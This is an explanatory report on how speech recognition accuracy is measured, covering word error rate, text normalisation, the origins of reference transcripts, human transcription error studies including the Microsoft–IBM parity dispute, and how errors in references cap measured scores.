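# Why measured speech recognition accuracy levels off near human transcription error

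## How is a speech recogniser's accuracy measured?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, voice assistants, video captions and meeting transcripts depend on it. A recogniser takes in a digital recording, which is a list of numbers tracing the sound wave (8,000 per second for telephone speech, 16,000 in most research collections), and puts out a string of words. Engineers have redesigned recognisers several times. Older systems combined a statistical model of speech sounds with a separate model of word order, while most current ones are neural networks that go directly from sound to text, such as OpenAI's Whisper, first trained on 680,000 hours of audio. The scoring method has changed much less. Researchers compare the system's output with a transcript produced by people and count the words that differ.

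A benchmark standardises that comparison so that different teams can repeat it. It consists of test recordings, a reference transcript (or "reference") for each one, which counts as the correct answer, and a scoring program. Many benchmarks combine several test sets and publish a ranking. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark that included 64 models in October 2025. Its English ranking averages scores over eight test sets, which range from about three hours to 119 hours of audio. Benchmark designers must also choose how to weight the test sets. *ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022), which presents an earlier benchmark of the same kind, gives every data set equal weight for lack of a fair criterion for weighting them differently, so five hours of parliamentary speeches count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

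### Counting the errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system substituted, D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words in the reference transcript. A lower word error rate is better.

Before anyone can count, the two texts have to line up. Take an invented reference of twelve words, "the committee will meet again on Tuesday to discuss the new budget", and suppose that the system output is "the committee will meet on Thursday to discuss the new draft budget". Both have twelve words. Compare them position by position and seven words fail to match, because the missing "again" shifts everything after it one place to the left until the extra "draft" shifts it back. That is plainly too harsh. The scoring program therefore looks for the smallest number of edits that turns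 the reference into the system output, a number that computer scientists call the Levenshtein distance. Each substitution, deletion or insertion costs one and a match costs nothing, as Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechColab Leaderboard*, set out for their own scoring software. Here the cheapest alignment has three edits:

| Reference | System output | Count |
|---|---|---|
| the committee will meet | the committee will meet | 4 correct |
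| again | (nothing) | 1 deletion |
| on | on | 1 correct |
| Tuesday | Thursday | 1 substitution |
| to discuss the new | to discuss the new | 4 correct |
| (nothing) | draft | 1 insertion |
| budget | budget | 1 correct |

Three errors over twelve reference words give a WER of 25%. The WER for a whole test set is usually the total number of errors across all recordings divided by the total number of reference words, so a long recording counts for more than a short one.

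WER can exceed 100%, although it is written as a percentage, because the denominator counts only the words in the reference and the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes I think so", the three insertions over one reference word give a WER of 300%.

WER also treats every word alike. In the example, "Thursday" would send people to the meeting on the wrong day, while the missing "again" would hardly matter, but each counts as one error. Dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the". Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, suggested also reporting precision, the share of output words that are correct. Precision doesn't penalise omissions, which suits human transcribers because they tend to skip stutters and other words that carry little meaning. Published comparisons still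 mostly use WER.

### Making the two texts comparable

A reference might have "Mr." where the system output has "mister", and nobody wants to count that as a recognition error. So the scoring program first rewrites both texts to a common form, a step called text normalisation. Three of the rewrites that Du and colleagues list give the idea:

- "And then there was Broad Street." becomes "AND THEN THERE WAS BROAD STREET." (a separate rule removes the punctuation).
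- "gave him $100" becomes "gave him one hundred dollars".
- "uh yeah um that's good" becomes "yeah that's good".

The rules for standardising transcripts before scoring can change error rates more than a new model does. In 2022 and 2023, Du and colleagues ran 19 old and new systems on speech from podcasts and YouTube, and switched off one rule at a time during scoring. With punctuation left in, the error rate of the second version of Whisper's large model rose from 9.19% to 22.43%, and it fell from second place to fourteenth. Microsoft's commercial service rose only from 9.02% to 9.81% and stayed first. The recognised words were the same in both scorings, so the gap came from how each system used commas and full stops. Leaving in "uh" and "um" added roughly half a percentage point to one point for most systems, which is not small when the better ones have error rates near 10%. Differences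 between British and American spelling had almost no effect.

The effect of normalisation also depends on the test set. Gandhi and colleagues tuned a Whisper model separately to each data set in their collection. On recordings of company earnings calls, where the references have capitals and punctuation, full normalisation cut the model's WER from 16.0% to 9.9%. On the easier half of an audiobook test, where the references have neither, it cut WER from 2.2% to 2.1%.

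Some pairs, such as "gonna" and "going to", have no obvious common form, so the software by Du and colleagues accepts whichever version the reference has. The scoring rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the main evaluations of telephone speech, instead expand contractions, so that "I'm" becomes "I am" in both the reference and the recogniser's output. Faria and colleagues point out that a single "I'm", right or wrong, then often counts twice. The NIST rules also let a system omit hesitations without penalty, whereas the Open ASR Leaderboard strips fillers such as "uh" and "mhm" before scoring. All of these choices depend on transcription conventions, the rules on what to write down, and more than one set of conventions is defensible.

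Normalisation and all the scoring steps after it work only on text. The scoring program never opens the audio file, so it compares the recogniser's output with the reference rather than with what the speaker said. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reference that reads "in a position" where the audio supports "in a role". A recogniser that writes "role" gets a substitution error, while one that writes "position" gets full marks. No normalisation rule can fix this, because "role" and "position" are different words. The score is therefore only as reliable as the reference, so it matters how people produce references.

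### Where the references come from

The most expensive way to produce a transcript is to have people type what they hear and check each other's work. *Linguistic Resources for Meeting Speech Recognition* (Glenn and Strassel, 2006) describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania centre that supplies speech data to researchers, did this for recordings of business meetings. An annotator worked through one speaker's microphone at a time, cut the sound into segments of about three to eight seconds, and typed every word, including restarts and half-finished words. Annotators marked a segment as uncertain if they had to play it three or more times. In a second pass, annotators checked the words and segment boundaries and returned to the uncertain segments, and the team leader then made a final pass. Senior annotators listened to all the speakers together to settle names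 and jargon. One hour of meeting, with six participants on average, took around 65 hours of labour.

The consortium also had a quick method, which took about 18 hours of labour per hour of meeting. Software cut the segments, and the annotator typed in a single pass without looking up technical terms. Glenn and Strassel compared the two methods on the same recordings. Where the careful transcript has "I've usually", the quick one has "I officially", marked as a guess. In one passage with a weak signal, the quick version lacks about half the words. They did not measure the overall difference because the segments did not match well enough for their software to compare. Both methods aim to record every word as spoken, but the quick one does so less accurately. Glenn and Strassel thought it was useful mainly for producing large amounts of training data. They reserved careful transcription for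 tests, although even careful transcribers disagree on some words.

Two of the oldest test sets still in use consist of telephone calls transcribed by people. Switchboard is a collection of about 2,430 conversations, averaging six minutes, by more than 500 American speakers, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *swb1 manual*. The "Switchboard benchmark" is a much smaller set that NIST used in an evaluation in 2000. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Speech* describes it as 20 previously unreleased calls in which an automatic operator connected recruited speakers and gave them a topic. Much of the argument about human-level accuracy has been based on these calls, which total about 100 minutes. The other 20 calls in the evaluation came from CallHome, a collection of unscripted conversations. Most callers rang family or close friends and chose their own topics,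 according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *CALLHOME American English Speech* (1997). CallHome is harder to transcribe, and the Whisper model that Gandhi and colleagues tuned to telephone speech had a WER of 7.8% on Switchboard and 13.5% on CallHome after normalisation.

*Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022) is a newer set of 125 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors. The calls total 119 hours, come from companies based in 27 countries and contain a wide range of accents. Professional transcribers at Rev.com, where the team works, typed the calls verbatim, and a separate group of graders checked each transcript. Rev also builds recognisers, and the paper tests two of them on the set. The team had already explained in *Earnings-21* (2021), the set's predecessor, that it prefers verbatim text because real speech is full of stutters and repetitions,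 and a test should include them. If a benchmark's normalisation deletes every "uh" before scoring, some of that verbatim detail has no effect on the score.

Starting from existing text is far cheaper. LibriSpeech, perhaps the best-known test in the field, takes its audio from LibriVox, where volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud, and its words from the Project Gutenberg editions of those books. The whole collection is about 1,000 hours long, according to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page, and its makers used a computer to split the audio and align it with the printed text. It has two test sets of a little over five hours each. The "clean" set contains speakers whom an earlier recogniser had transcribed with few errors, and the "other" set contains more difficult speech. Because the reference text was written before the recording, it doesn't reflect any words the reader skips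 or swaps, and only a check during alignment can catch the mismatch. Spelling in the old books also varies. Lebryk and colleagues note that "any one" and "anyone" both occur in the references, though they sound the same.

Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) built *VoxPopuli* from recordings of European Parliament sessions from 2009 to 2020 and the parliament's official transcripts of its plenary debates. The published timestamps were often wrong, so the team first used software to identify who was speaking when. They then used a speech recogniser to align each transcript with the audio, and cut the result into utterances of at most 20 seconds. To remove bad matches, they discarded any piece of transcript that differed from the recogniser's own output in more than 20% of its characters. The English part has 543 hours of transcribed speech, of which about five make up the test set.

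That filter catches a transcript that belongs to a different speech, but it is much too coarse to catch an editor's changes. An average VoxPopuli utterance has 26 words, or about 150 characters, so a missing "thank you" changes only about 7% of them and easily passes. Lebryk and colleagues found that such omitted courtesies are a characteristic error of VoxPopuli references. For example, a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" and the reference begins at "Mr President". Other groups that built speech collections from parliaments met the same problem. *EuroSpeech* (2025) describes parliamentary transcripts as often non-verbatim, and *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (2024) explains that parliaments publish them to help the public follow the debates, not for use in linguistics or speech technology.

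Neither the parliamentary record nor the printed book was meant to be a verbatim transcript. The book usually comes close because the person reading aloud is trying to follow it. The parliamentary editor, however, changes what was said so that it reads well. The scoring program still treats a VoxPopuli reference the same way as one that took three rounds of listening, and a leaderboard averages the results.

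A recogniser that scores 3% on one of these test sets has about three errors counted against it for every hundred words in the reference, after normalisation. Any of the three could be a word that the recogniser got wrong, or a "thank you" that the speaker said and an editor removed from the reference. The score alone therefore doesn't separate the recogniser's mistakes from mistakes in the reference.

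## How accurate are human transcribers?

No perfect transcript of a telephone call exists to grade people against. To measure human accuracy, researchers score one person's transcript of a recording against a transcript made by other people and report the word error rate, as they would for a machine. This rate counts the mistakes in both transcripts, so it usually overstates the error in either one.

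For most of two decades, researchers quoted a 4% error rate for human transcription of telephone conversations. Richard Lippmann published the figure in a 1997 comparison of human and machine recognition. Stolcke and Droppo looked up its source for *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) and found only a "personal communication" with no data attached. The figure may well have been a good guess, since better-documented measurements put very careful transcribers close to 4%, but they put ordinary professionals well above it.

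### How far careful transcribers disagree

In the early 2000s DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a speech recognition programme called EARS, with a target of 5.6% word errors for 2007. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied the reference transcripts, checked how close people came to that target. Its staff retranscribed 36 calls between strangers from the programme's 2003 test and compared the new transcripts with the existing ones. *What is Quality?* (Cieri 2006), a conference talk from the consortium, reports 4.1% disagreement with one set as the reference and 4.5% with the other.

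The difference between the two figures is surprisingly large. Swapping which transcript serves as the reference turns insertions into deletions but leaves the number of edits the same, and two transcripts that agree on about 96% of their words can't differ much in length, so the error rate should barely change. The gap probably comes from scoring rules that treat the two transcripts differently, such as the NIST allowance for hesitations that a system leaves out.

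These transcripts took a lot of work to produce. Strassel (2004), in *Linguistic Resources for Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text*, puts careful transcription for EARS at forty or more hours of work per hour of speech, and gives a target of five hours for the quick method. Cieri's comparison included quick transcripts of the same material, which differed from the two careful versions by 6.5% and 6.2%. Transcripts from the commercial company WordWave differed from them by 6.3% and 6.6%.

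The consortium's fuller study, *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010), also found that careful transcribers agree more than quick ones do. Later papers quote the consortium's figure for quick transcription as 9.6%, well above the numbers in Cieri's talk. That figure probably comes from comparing two quick transcripts, so mistakes in both count.

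Most disagreements between the careful transcribers came from judgement calls, not carelessness. Consortium staff sorted 552 discrepancies from six of the calls into transcriber errors, judgement calls and insignificant differences. About 95% of the discrepancies between careful transcripts were judgement calls, according to *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019). For example, one transcriber hears a faint "uh" that the other doesn't, or types a broken-off word where the other types a hesitation. Contractions and fast speech caused others. When the staff left broken-off words and hesitations out of the count, disagreement fell by 1.5 percentage points, more than a third of the total. Scoring against five independent transcripts instead of one lowered it by 2.3 points.

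The sample was only six calls, and the consortium was assessing its own work, but the result suggests that more care would not have removed most of the disagreement. It also made the EARS target of 5.6% awkward, because a system that reached it would be only about one and a half percentage points from the best human score. Cieri's slide on the results ends with a call for better human transcription.

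Transcribers agree much more closely on planned speech. On six broadcast news programmes from the same 2003 test, the consortium's transcribers disagreed on 1.3% of words, or 0.9% under a later list that accepts more equivalent spellings. Zayats and colleagues cite consortium estimates of 1.3% to 6.3% for English news, interviews and meetings. The estimates are 3.1% to 8.3% for Arabic and 6.1% to 9.5% for Chinese. A "human error rate" for speech is therefore of little use without knowing which recordings and method produced it.

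### The dispute over human parity

The best-known measurements of human transcription error come from an argument between Microsoft and IBM about the Switchboard and CallHome halves of NIST's 2000 test. The argument began with a Microsoft paper, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). To measure professionals' error rate under normal working conditions, the Microsoft team added the test calls, without comment, to one of the batches of recordings the company sent every week to a large commercial transcription vendor. One transcriber typed each clip from scratch, and a second person listened and corrected the text. Both heard the same short clips as the recogniser, each from only one side of the call.

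The vendor's transcripts had a WER of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's recogniser. The Switchboard margin is about 20 words in 21,400, and Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the project, report that NIST's standard significance tests found no difference between human and machine. The team had adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to match the conventions of the references, which Stolcke and Droppo call "cheating" in the transcribers' favour. The machine result came from a combination of many neural networks, none of which individually did better than 6.4% on Switchboard.

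Quick transcription had produced most of the training data for that recogniser. Xiong and colleagues point out that its error rate was therefore well below the level of disagreement in its training text. This is possible because different transcribers make different mistakes, and over 2,000 hours of speech many of those mistakes cancel out.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought 5.9% looked too high beside the old figure of 4%. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they report their own measurement on the same calls, made with Appen, a transcription company. Appen picked three transcribers for the quality of their past work and familiarised them with the Linguistic Data Consortium's conventions. Each transcriber worked independently and listened to the audio three or four times. A senior transcriber then checked all three versions.

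| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, after second listener | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM transcriber 1, before and after check | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM transcriber 2, before and after check | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM transcriber 3, before and after check | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's recogniser (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's recogniser (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

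IBM's human benchmark was the error rate of its best transcriber after the transcripts were checked, which was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Its own recogniser came close to that benchmark on Switchboard but was far from it on CallHome, where Saon and colleagues called parity "a distant dream".

Stolcke and Droppo compared how IBM and Microsoft measured human transcription error. IBM's transcription vendor knew about the experiment and took an active part in it, while Microsoft's did not know about it. IBM used selected transcribers who knew the conventions and made 12 to 18 passes over the audio in total. It then chose the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test itself, which is a little like training three recognisers and reporting the one that did best on the test. IBM's transcribers could also hear the entire conversation, as the IBM authors told Stolcke and Droppo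 privately.

IBM's use of its best transcriber's result explains only part of the gap between its error rates and Microsoft's. After checking, IBM's three transcribers averaged 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. Choosing the best one therefore accounts for 0.2 of the 0.8 percentage points between the companies on Switchboard, and 0.6 of the 4.5 on CallHome. The senior check lowered IBM's averages by about half a point on both sets, but Microsoft's vendor also used a second listener. Most of the CallHome gap must therefore have another cause.

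Access to the whole call is one plausible explanation for the gap. CallHome speakers, talking mostly to family and close friends, mention people and events without explanation, and a transcriber who has heard the previous five minutes can get used to the voices and names in a way that someone with a three-second clip can't. Saon and colleagues traced the gap mainly to words that Microsoft's transcribers had left out. On CallHome, those transcribers dropped "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, against 20, 18 and 15 for IBM's best transcriber. Isolated clips, ordinary working conditions and fewer passes could all have contributed, but neither experiment varied them one at a time.

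Microsoft's claim of parity therefore holds against a professional service that works on isolated clips at its normal pace. It fails against selected transcribers with more time and context, narrowly on Switchboard and by a wide margin on CallHome. People could also do better than IBM's figures. Stolcke and Droppo note that more transcribers could take part or confer about their disagreements, and they ask where to "draw the line on human effort". All these scores depend on the original reference transcripts, whose errors Faria and colleagues corrected in a 2022 re-scoring.

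Saon and colleagues also objected to the Switchboard result because 36 of the 40 speakers in that half of the test appear in the training data. A recogniser might have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four speakers and found that the machine made more errors on them, 7.5% against 5.9% for the rest. But the human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. Those four people were probably just harder to understand, though with so few speakers the check is weak.

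### Similar totals, different mistakes

Two transcribers who each get 6% of the words wrong may or may not get the same words wrong. Stolcke and Droppo studied this using the transcripts from the Microsoft experiment. For each side of each call, they computed one error rate for the people and one for the machine. The correlation between the two rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The machine had great trouble with two CallHome speakers who each shared a telephone line with someone who said much more. Without those two speakers, the CallHome correlation rose to 0.80.

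Speakers who are hard for people to transcribe tend to be hard for machines too. Part of that correlation may come from the scoring, however, because the researchers scored both against the same reference transcripts. If the reference for one call contains many mistakes, both error rates go up, even if the person and the machine transcribed everything correctly.

The most common errors were also similar. Both people and the machine confused "was" with "is" and "and" with "in", and left out "I", "it" and "a". The one exception was that the machine often wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where a speaker hesitated with "uh". It did this 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with five and four times for people. The two sounds are similar, but a speaker says "uh" to keep the turn, while a listener says "uh-huh" to let the other person carry on. Stolcke and Droppo suppose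 that people are keenly aware of this difference, and their recogniser had no model of the dialogue.

Some of the human errors occur mainly because transcribers can't hear how a name is spelled. One CallHome reference contains the name "Bentsy", which Microsoft's transcribers wrote as "Bensi" seven times and IBM's best transcriber wrote as "Benji" ten times. Each of these counts as a full error under WER.

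Stolcke and Droppo also set up a guessing game at a speech conference in New Orleans in 2017. Visitors saw the reference for one utterance beside the human and machine transcripts, with the discrepancies highlighted, and guessed which transcript was which. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. Most had some background in speech processing, and the researchers had told them about the mix-up between "uh" and "uh-huh". They saw only text because the audio playback didn't work. They also judged single utterances, so they could easily have missed a tendency that shows up over a whole call.

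In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (2021), Mansfield, Ng and colleagues rescored the same Microsoft transcripts. They could not reproduce the published error rates because the text cleaning in the earlier work was not documented in enough detail. Under their own normalisation, the error rates were 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for people on Switchboard, and 12.9% and 14.0% on CallHome. The totals were still close, but people tended to leave words out, while the machine tended to write the wrong word. The machine had 31% fewer deletions than people on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome.

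The difference was largest for what Mansfield and colleagues call conversational words, which include hesitations, acknowledgements and discourse cues. People missed 8% of these on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. On CallHome, however, the machine was 80% more likely than a person to mistake a content word, such as a noun or verb, for another word. For example, it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise".

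This makes the matching lists of common errors weaker evidence of similarity, since "I", "and" and "it" are among the most frequent words in English and will head almost anybody's list. Mansfield and colleagues divided the errors of each type by how often the words occur, which makes the contrast visible. The omissions also affect the total error rates. Most readers wouldn't miss an "uh-huh" that a transcriber skipped, but a recogniser can gain on people in WER by catching such words while still doing worse on the words that matter to the meaning.

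### The words people miss

The test calls hold only about 43,000 words. The full Switchboard collection, which is used to train recognisers, allows a much larger comparison because its transcripts exist in several versions. According to *Improved Monosyllabic Word Modeling on SWITCHBOARD* (Hamaker, Deshmukh and colleagues, 1998), court reporters typed the first half of the calls and hourly workers at Texas Instruments typed the second half. Research groups then made their own corrections, and many versions were in circulation by 1998. That year, Hamaker's team at Mississippi State University set out to correct the whole collection. Its validators edited the existing text where it didn't match the audio, and could play each side of a call separately after software had reduced the echo.

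The team tested its validators by giving them all the same conversation, then settled the differences to produce an agreed version, as described on the *Cross-Validation* page of the university's Institute for Signal and Information Processing (ISIP). On fairly clean speech the validators averaged 2.6% errors, compared with 8% for the transcripts in general use. A further pass, in which they listened to the calls word by word, reduced the rate to 1.5%, and the best validators got below 0.5%. But this work tired people quickly, and Hamaker and colleagues doubted it was feasible on a large scale.

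The 2.6% error rate is not directly comparable to the Linguistic Data Consortium's 4.1% because the tests were different. The Mississippi validators worked on easier stretches of speech, and their own transcripts had gone into the agreed version. The consortium compared two finished transcripts without reconciling them first.

Hamaker, Deshmukh and colleagues report in *Resegmentation and Transcription of SWITCHBOARD* that 36% of the remaining errors were contractions that a validator had typed as two words. Another 31% were substitutions, 27% were omitted words and 6% were added words. The hardest cases were words that the caller had mumbled, distorted or said too fast. Validators sometimes had to make an educated guess even after listening dozens of times with all the context available.

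Zayats and colleagues compared the Mississippi transcripts with an earlier version of the same conversations from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts that linguists have annotated for grammar. About 5% of the 1.3 million words differed. Earlier estimates of the error in the original transcripts were 8% to 10%, but Zayats and colleagues did not count some differences that came only from changed conventions, and the Treebank project had already fixed some mistakes.

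Common words accounted for the most errors, roughly in proportion to their frequency. Content words are rarer, and speakers pronounce them more clearly. Hesitations, interjections, acknowledgements and word fragments, such as the "w-" of someone who starts to say "went" and stops, went wrong more often than their frequency would suggest. The Mississippi transcripts contain about two and a half times as many fragments as the Treebank ones, partly because transcribers following the Mississippi guidelines marked a fragment even when they couldn't tell which word the speaker had begun. Leaving out single-sound fragments lowers the overall difference only from 5% to 4.7%.

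Errors of every kind were more common where the speaker stumbled. In one example, the earlier transcript has "the whole whole thing" and the careful one has "the whole the whole thing". The first transcriber evidently noticed the repetition and simplified it. In other places, the earlier transcript omits the repetition altogether. Experience helps with some of this. Earlier research that Zayats and colleagues cite found that people who had transcribed only a few conversations made more mistakes with "um" and "uh".

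Human transcribers may make errors partly because they listen for meaning. In *Slips and errors in spoken data transcription* (2006), 20 people transcribed 22 short utterances and tended to preserve the meaning even where they altered the wording. In everyday listening, people usually follow the speaker's meaning and ignore false starts, so a transcriber who has to write every word must work against that habit. But Mansfield and colleagues note that hesitations and acknowledgements help people take turns and cope with a speaker's corrections, often without noticing. A recogniser for a spoken dialogue system may therefore need to catch more of them than a human transcriber does.

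### Why machines passed people on audiobooks

Recognisers overtook the published human scores early on speech read aloud. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues listed carefully read newspaper text among the tasks where machines had matched or passed people. LibriSpeech, the audiobook test, is the clearest case. For *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2015), the Chinese company Baidu paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe it. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the team kept the better transcript. The human WER was 5.83% on the "clean" test and 12.69% on the "other" test. Baidu's recogniser did better than people on the first, at 5.33%, and slightly worse on the second, at 13.25%.

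Machine error rates then kept falling. In 2020, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues reported in *wav2vec 2.0* error rates of 1.8% on the clean test and 3.3% on the other, about a third and a quarter of the human figures. Human error on a recording therefore does not set the lowest error rate a machine can reach.

Baidu's human error rates on LibriSpeech are a weak baseline because its workers were neither professional transcribers nor selected for accuracy, and they worked from short clips of books they had probably never read. Nobody seems to have measured human accuracy on LibriSpeech the way IBM did on Switchboard, with trained transcribers, whole recordings and a senior check. Transcribers working that way would very likely have an error rate below Baidu's 5.83%. The published comparison therefore can't settle whether machines transcribe audiobooks more accurately than a careful person does.

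The source of the reference transcripts matters more. People typed the Switchboard references while listening to the calls, and they had the same trouble with mumbled words and indistinct hesitations as anyone who transcribes the calls later. The LibriSpeech references come from the books the speakers were reading aloud, so they are correct even where a word sounds unclear, unless the reader departed from the text. Amodei and colleagues judged that errors in the existing references rarely exceeded 1%. Printed prose also contains very few of the stumbles and "uh-huhs" on which transcribers of conversation disagree.

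Scoring transcripts against a printed book can count errors against people who heard the words correctly. For example, a worker may hear an invented surname perfectly but spell it differently from the book. Training on hundreds of hours of similar books exposes a recogniser to their usual spelling conventions. This may account for some of its lead over people, but the two error rates alone don't show how much.

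The human error rate on a test is separate from the error rate in its reference transcripts. The two tend to be close on telephone calls, where listeners of similar skill produce both the test and reference transcripts, and far apart on audiobooks. A recogniser can easily beat the human error rate if the people tested were hurried or unfamiliar with the material. Reference errors are harder to overcome, because they count against a recogniser even when it transcribes every word correctly.

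## How do errors in the reference limit the measured score?

*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), a study of Amazon's voice assistant, describes the measured word error rate as an aggregate of the recogniser's errors and the reference's. The measured rate is close to the sum of the two error rates if the mistakes are unrelated, but it is lower when the recogniser makes the same mistakes as the reference, because those are scored as correct.

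The true error rate, e, is the share of words that differ between the system's output and what the speaker said. The reference error rate, r, is the share that differ between the reference and what the speaker said. The measured WER, m, is the share that differ between the output and the reference, and it is the only one of the three that a scoring program can compute. The derivation below is this report's own and uses only the definition of edit distance and elementary probability.

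### What edit distance guarantees

Edit distance behaves like distance on a map: going from one town to another by way of a third is never shorter than the direct route. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality. Here the three "towns" are the system output, the reference and the words the speaker actually said. One way to turn the output into the reference is to correct all the system's mistakes, which gives the spoken words, and then put in all the reference's mistakes. The scoring program looks for the smallest number of edits, so it can't count more than that. If the three texts have about the same length, dividing by the number of words gives m ≤ e + r. Applying the same argument to the other two sides of the triangle gives a lower limit, and together they are:

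|e − r| ≤ m ≤ e + r

For a recogniser that makes no mistakes, e is zero and both limits equal r, so its measured WER is r. This is the noise floor of the test. For example, if 3% of the reference is wrong, a perfect transcript has a measured WER of 3%.

A system can score below the noise floor only by making mistakes that match errors in the reference. With r at 3% and a measured WER of 2%, the system's true error rate must be at least 1%. Lebryk and colleagues estimate that roughly 3% of the reference words in VoxPopuli, the European Parliament test, are wrong, and conclude that any model with a WER below 3% must be reproducing some of those errors.

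The limits also show that a score alone gives only a rough estimate of the true error rate. If r is 3% and m is 5%, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. It is 2% if the system and the reference make mistakes on entirely different words, and 8% if the system copies every mistake in the reference and gets another 5% of words wrong.

Treating the reference and the speech as equally long introduces little error. In VoxPopuli's test set of nearly 50,000 words, Lebryk and colleagues flagged 441 edits where the reference omits something and 86 where it adds something. That makes the reference less than 1% shorter than the speech, which would change a WER of 5% by under 0.05 percentage points.

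### From limits to a formula

Narrowing the range down to one number requires knowing how often the two sets of mistakes coincide. Suppose that the system gets each spoken word either right or wrong, and so does the reference. Let b be the share of words that both get wrong, and s the share that both get wrong in the same way, for example where both have "position" and the speaker said "role". The scoring program then counts an error in three situations:

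- The system is wrong and the reference is right (e − b).
- The reference is wrong and the system is right (r − b).
- Both are wrong, but with different words (b − s).

Adding these up gives:

m = e + r − b − s

If the mistakes are independent, b is e times r. For a true error rate of 4% and a reference error rate of 3%, b is 0.12% of words. The value of s is even smaller, since there are usually many ways to get a word wrong. The measured WER is therefore only slightly less than e + r.

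*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) studies the same problem for programs that sort items into categories. It assumes a known labelling error rate and independent mistakes, and calculates how many imperfectly labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item. With only two categories, two wrong answers always agree, so s equals b and the formula becomes e + r − 2er. The main difference with words is that independent mistakes rarely match.

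The table shows what happens as a recogniser improves while the reference stays 3% wrong. It assumes independent mistakes and sets s to zero.

| True error rate | Measured WER | Relative fall from the row above | Share of counted errors where the system was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.9% | | 42% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 28% | 60% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 12% | 86% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 14% | 100% |

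True error rates of 4%, 2% and 1% are thus measured as roughly 7%, 5% and 4%. Each halving of the recogniser's mistakes lowers the measured WER by less than the last. Reducing the true error rate from 4% to 1% removes three-quarters of the mistakes but lowers the measured WER by only 42%.

Independent reference errors barely change the absolute differences between systems. Two systems with true error rates of 1% and 2% are still 0.97 percentage points apart in the measured scores. The reference errors add nearly the same amount to every system's measured error rate, which makes proportional improvements look smaller.

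A reference error rate of 3% is a reasonable assumption. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in ten commonly used test sets for images, text and audio. For speech, *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026), a paper about scoring software, puts the share of words with more than one acceptable spelling at 1% to 2%, even in clear recordings. The paper points out that if a model has a WER of 3% and missing alternatives in the reference account for 1.5 points, half of its errors are spurious. Scoring counts an unlisted spelling as an error even when the model recognized the word correctly.

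Once the recogniser's true error rate falls below r, its output is more accurate than the reference transcript used to score it. Email filtering reached this point earlier. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz report that labels from user feedback or outside reviewers had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. They think such labels are suitable for training filters, but that the errors are a problem when the labels are used as the correct answers for scoring.

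Errors in the reference limit the measured score much less when the recogniser itself is poor. In *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark*, Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025) examined a test for Faetar, a language without a standard spelling. The references sometimes spelled the same word in different ways, and the team had received many comments about their quality. An expert therefore grouped the variants, reducing the number of distinct forms in the test set from 2,509 to 1,742, and the team replaced each variant with its group's main form.

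The phone error rate, which counts individual speech sounds instead of words, rose from 31.6% to 36.2% when the team made the training and test transcripts consistent. When they changed only the test transcripts, it rose to 33.8%. Peckham and colleagues conclude that inconsistent transcription was not a major source of irreducible error, and they suspect the audio quality instead. The experiment doesn't isolate r perfectly, because mapping several pronunciations to one spelling also made the recogniser's task harder. But a few points of reference error could hardly be the main obstacle for a system that gets nearly a third of the sounds wrong.

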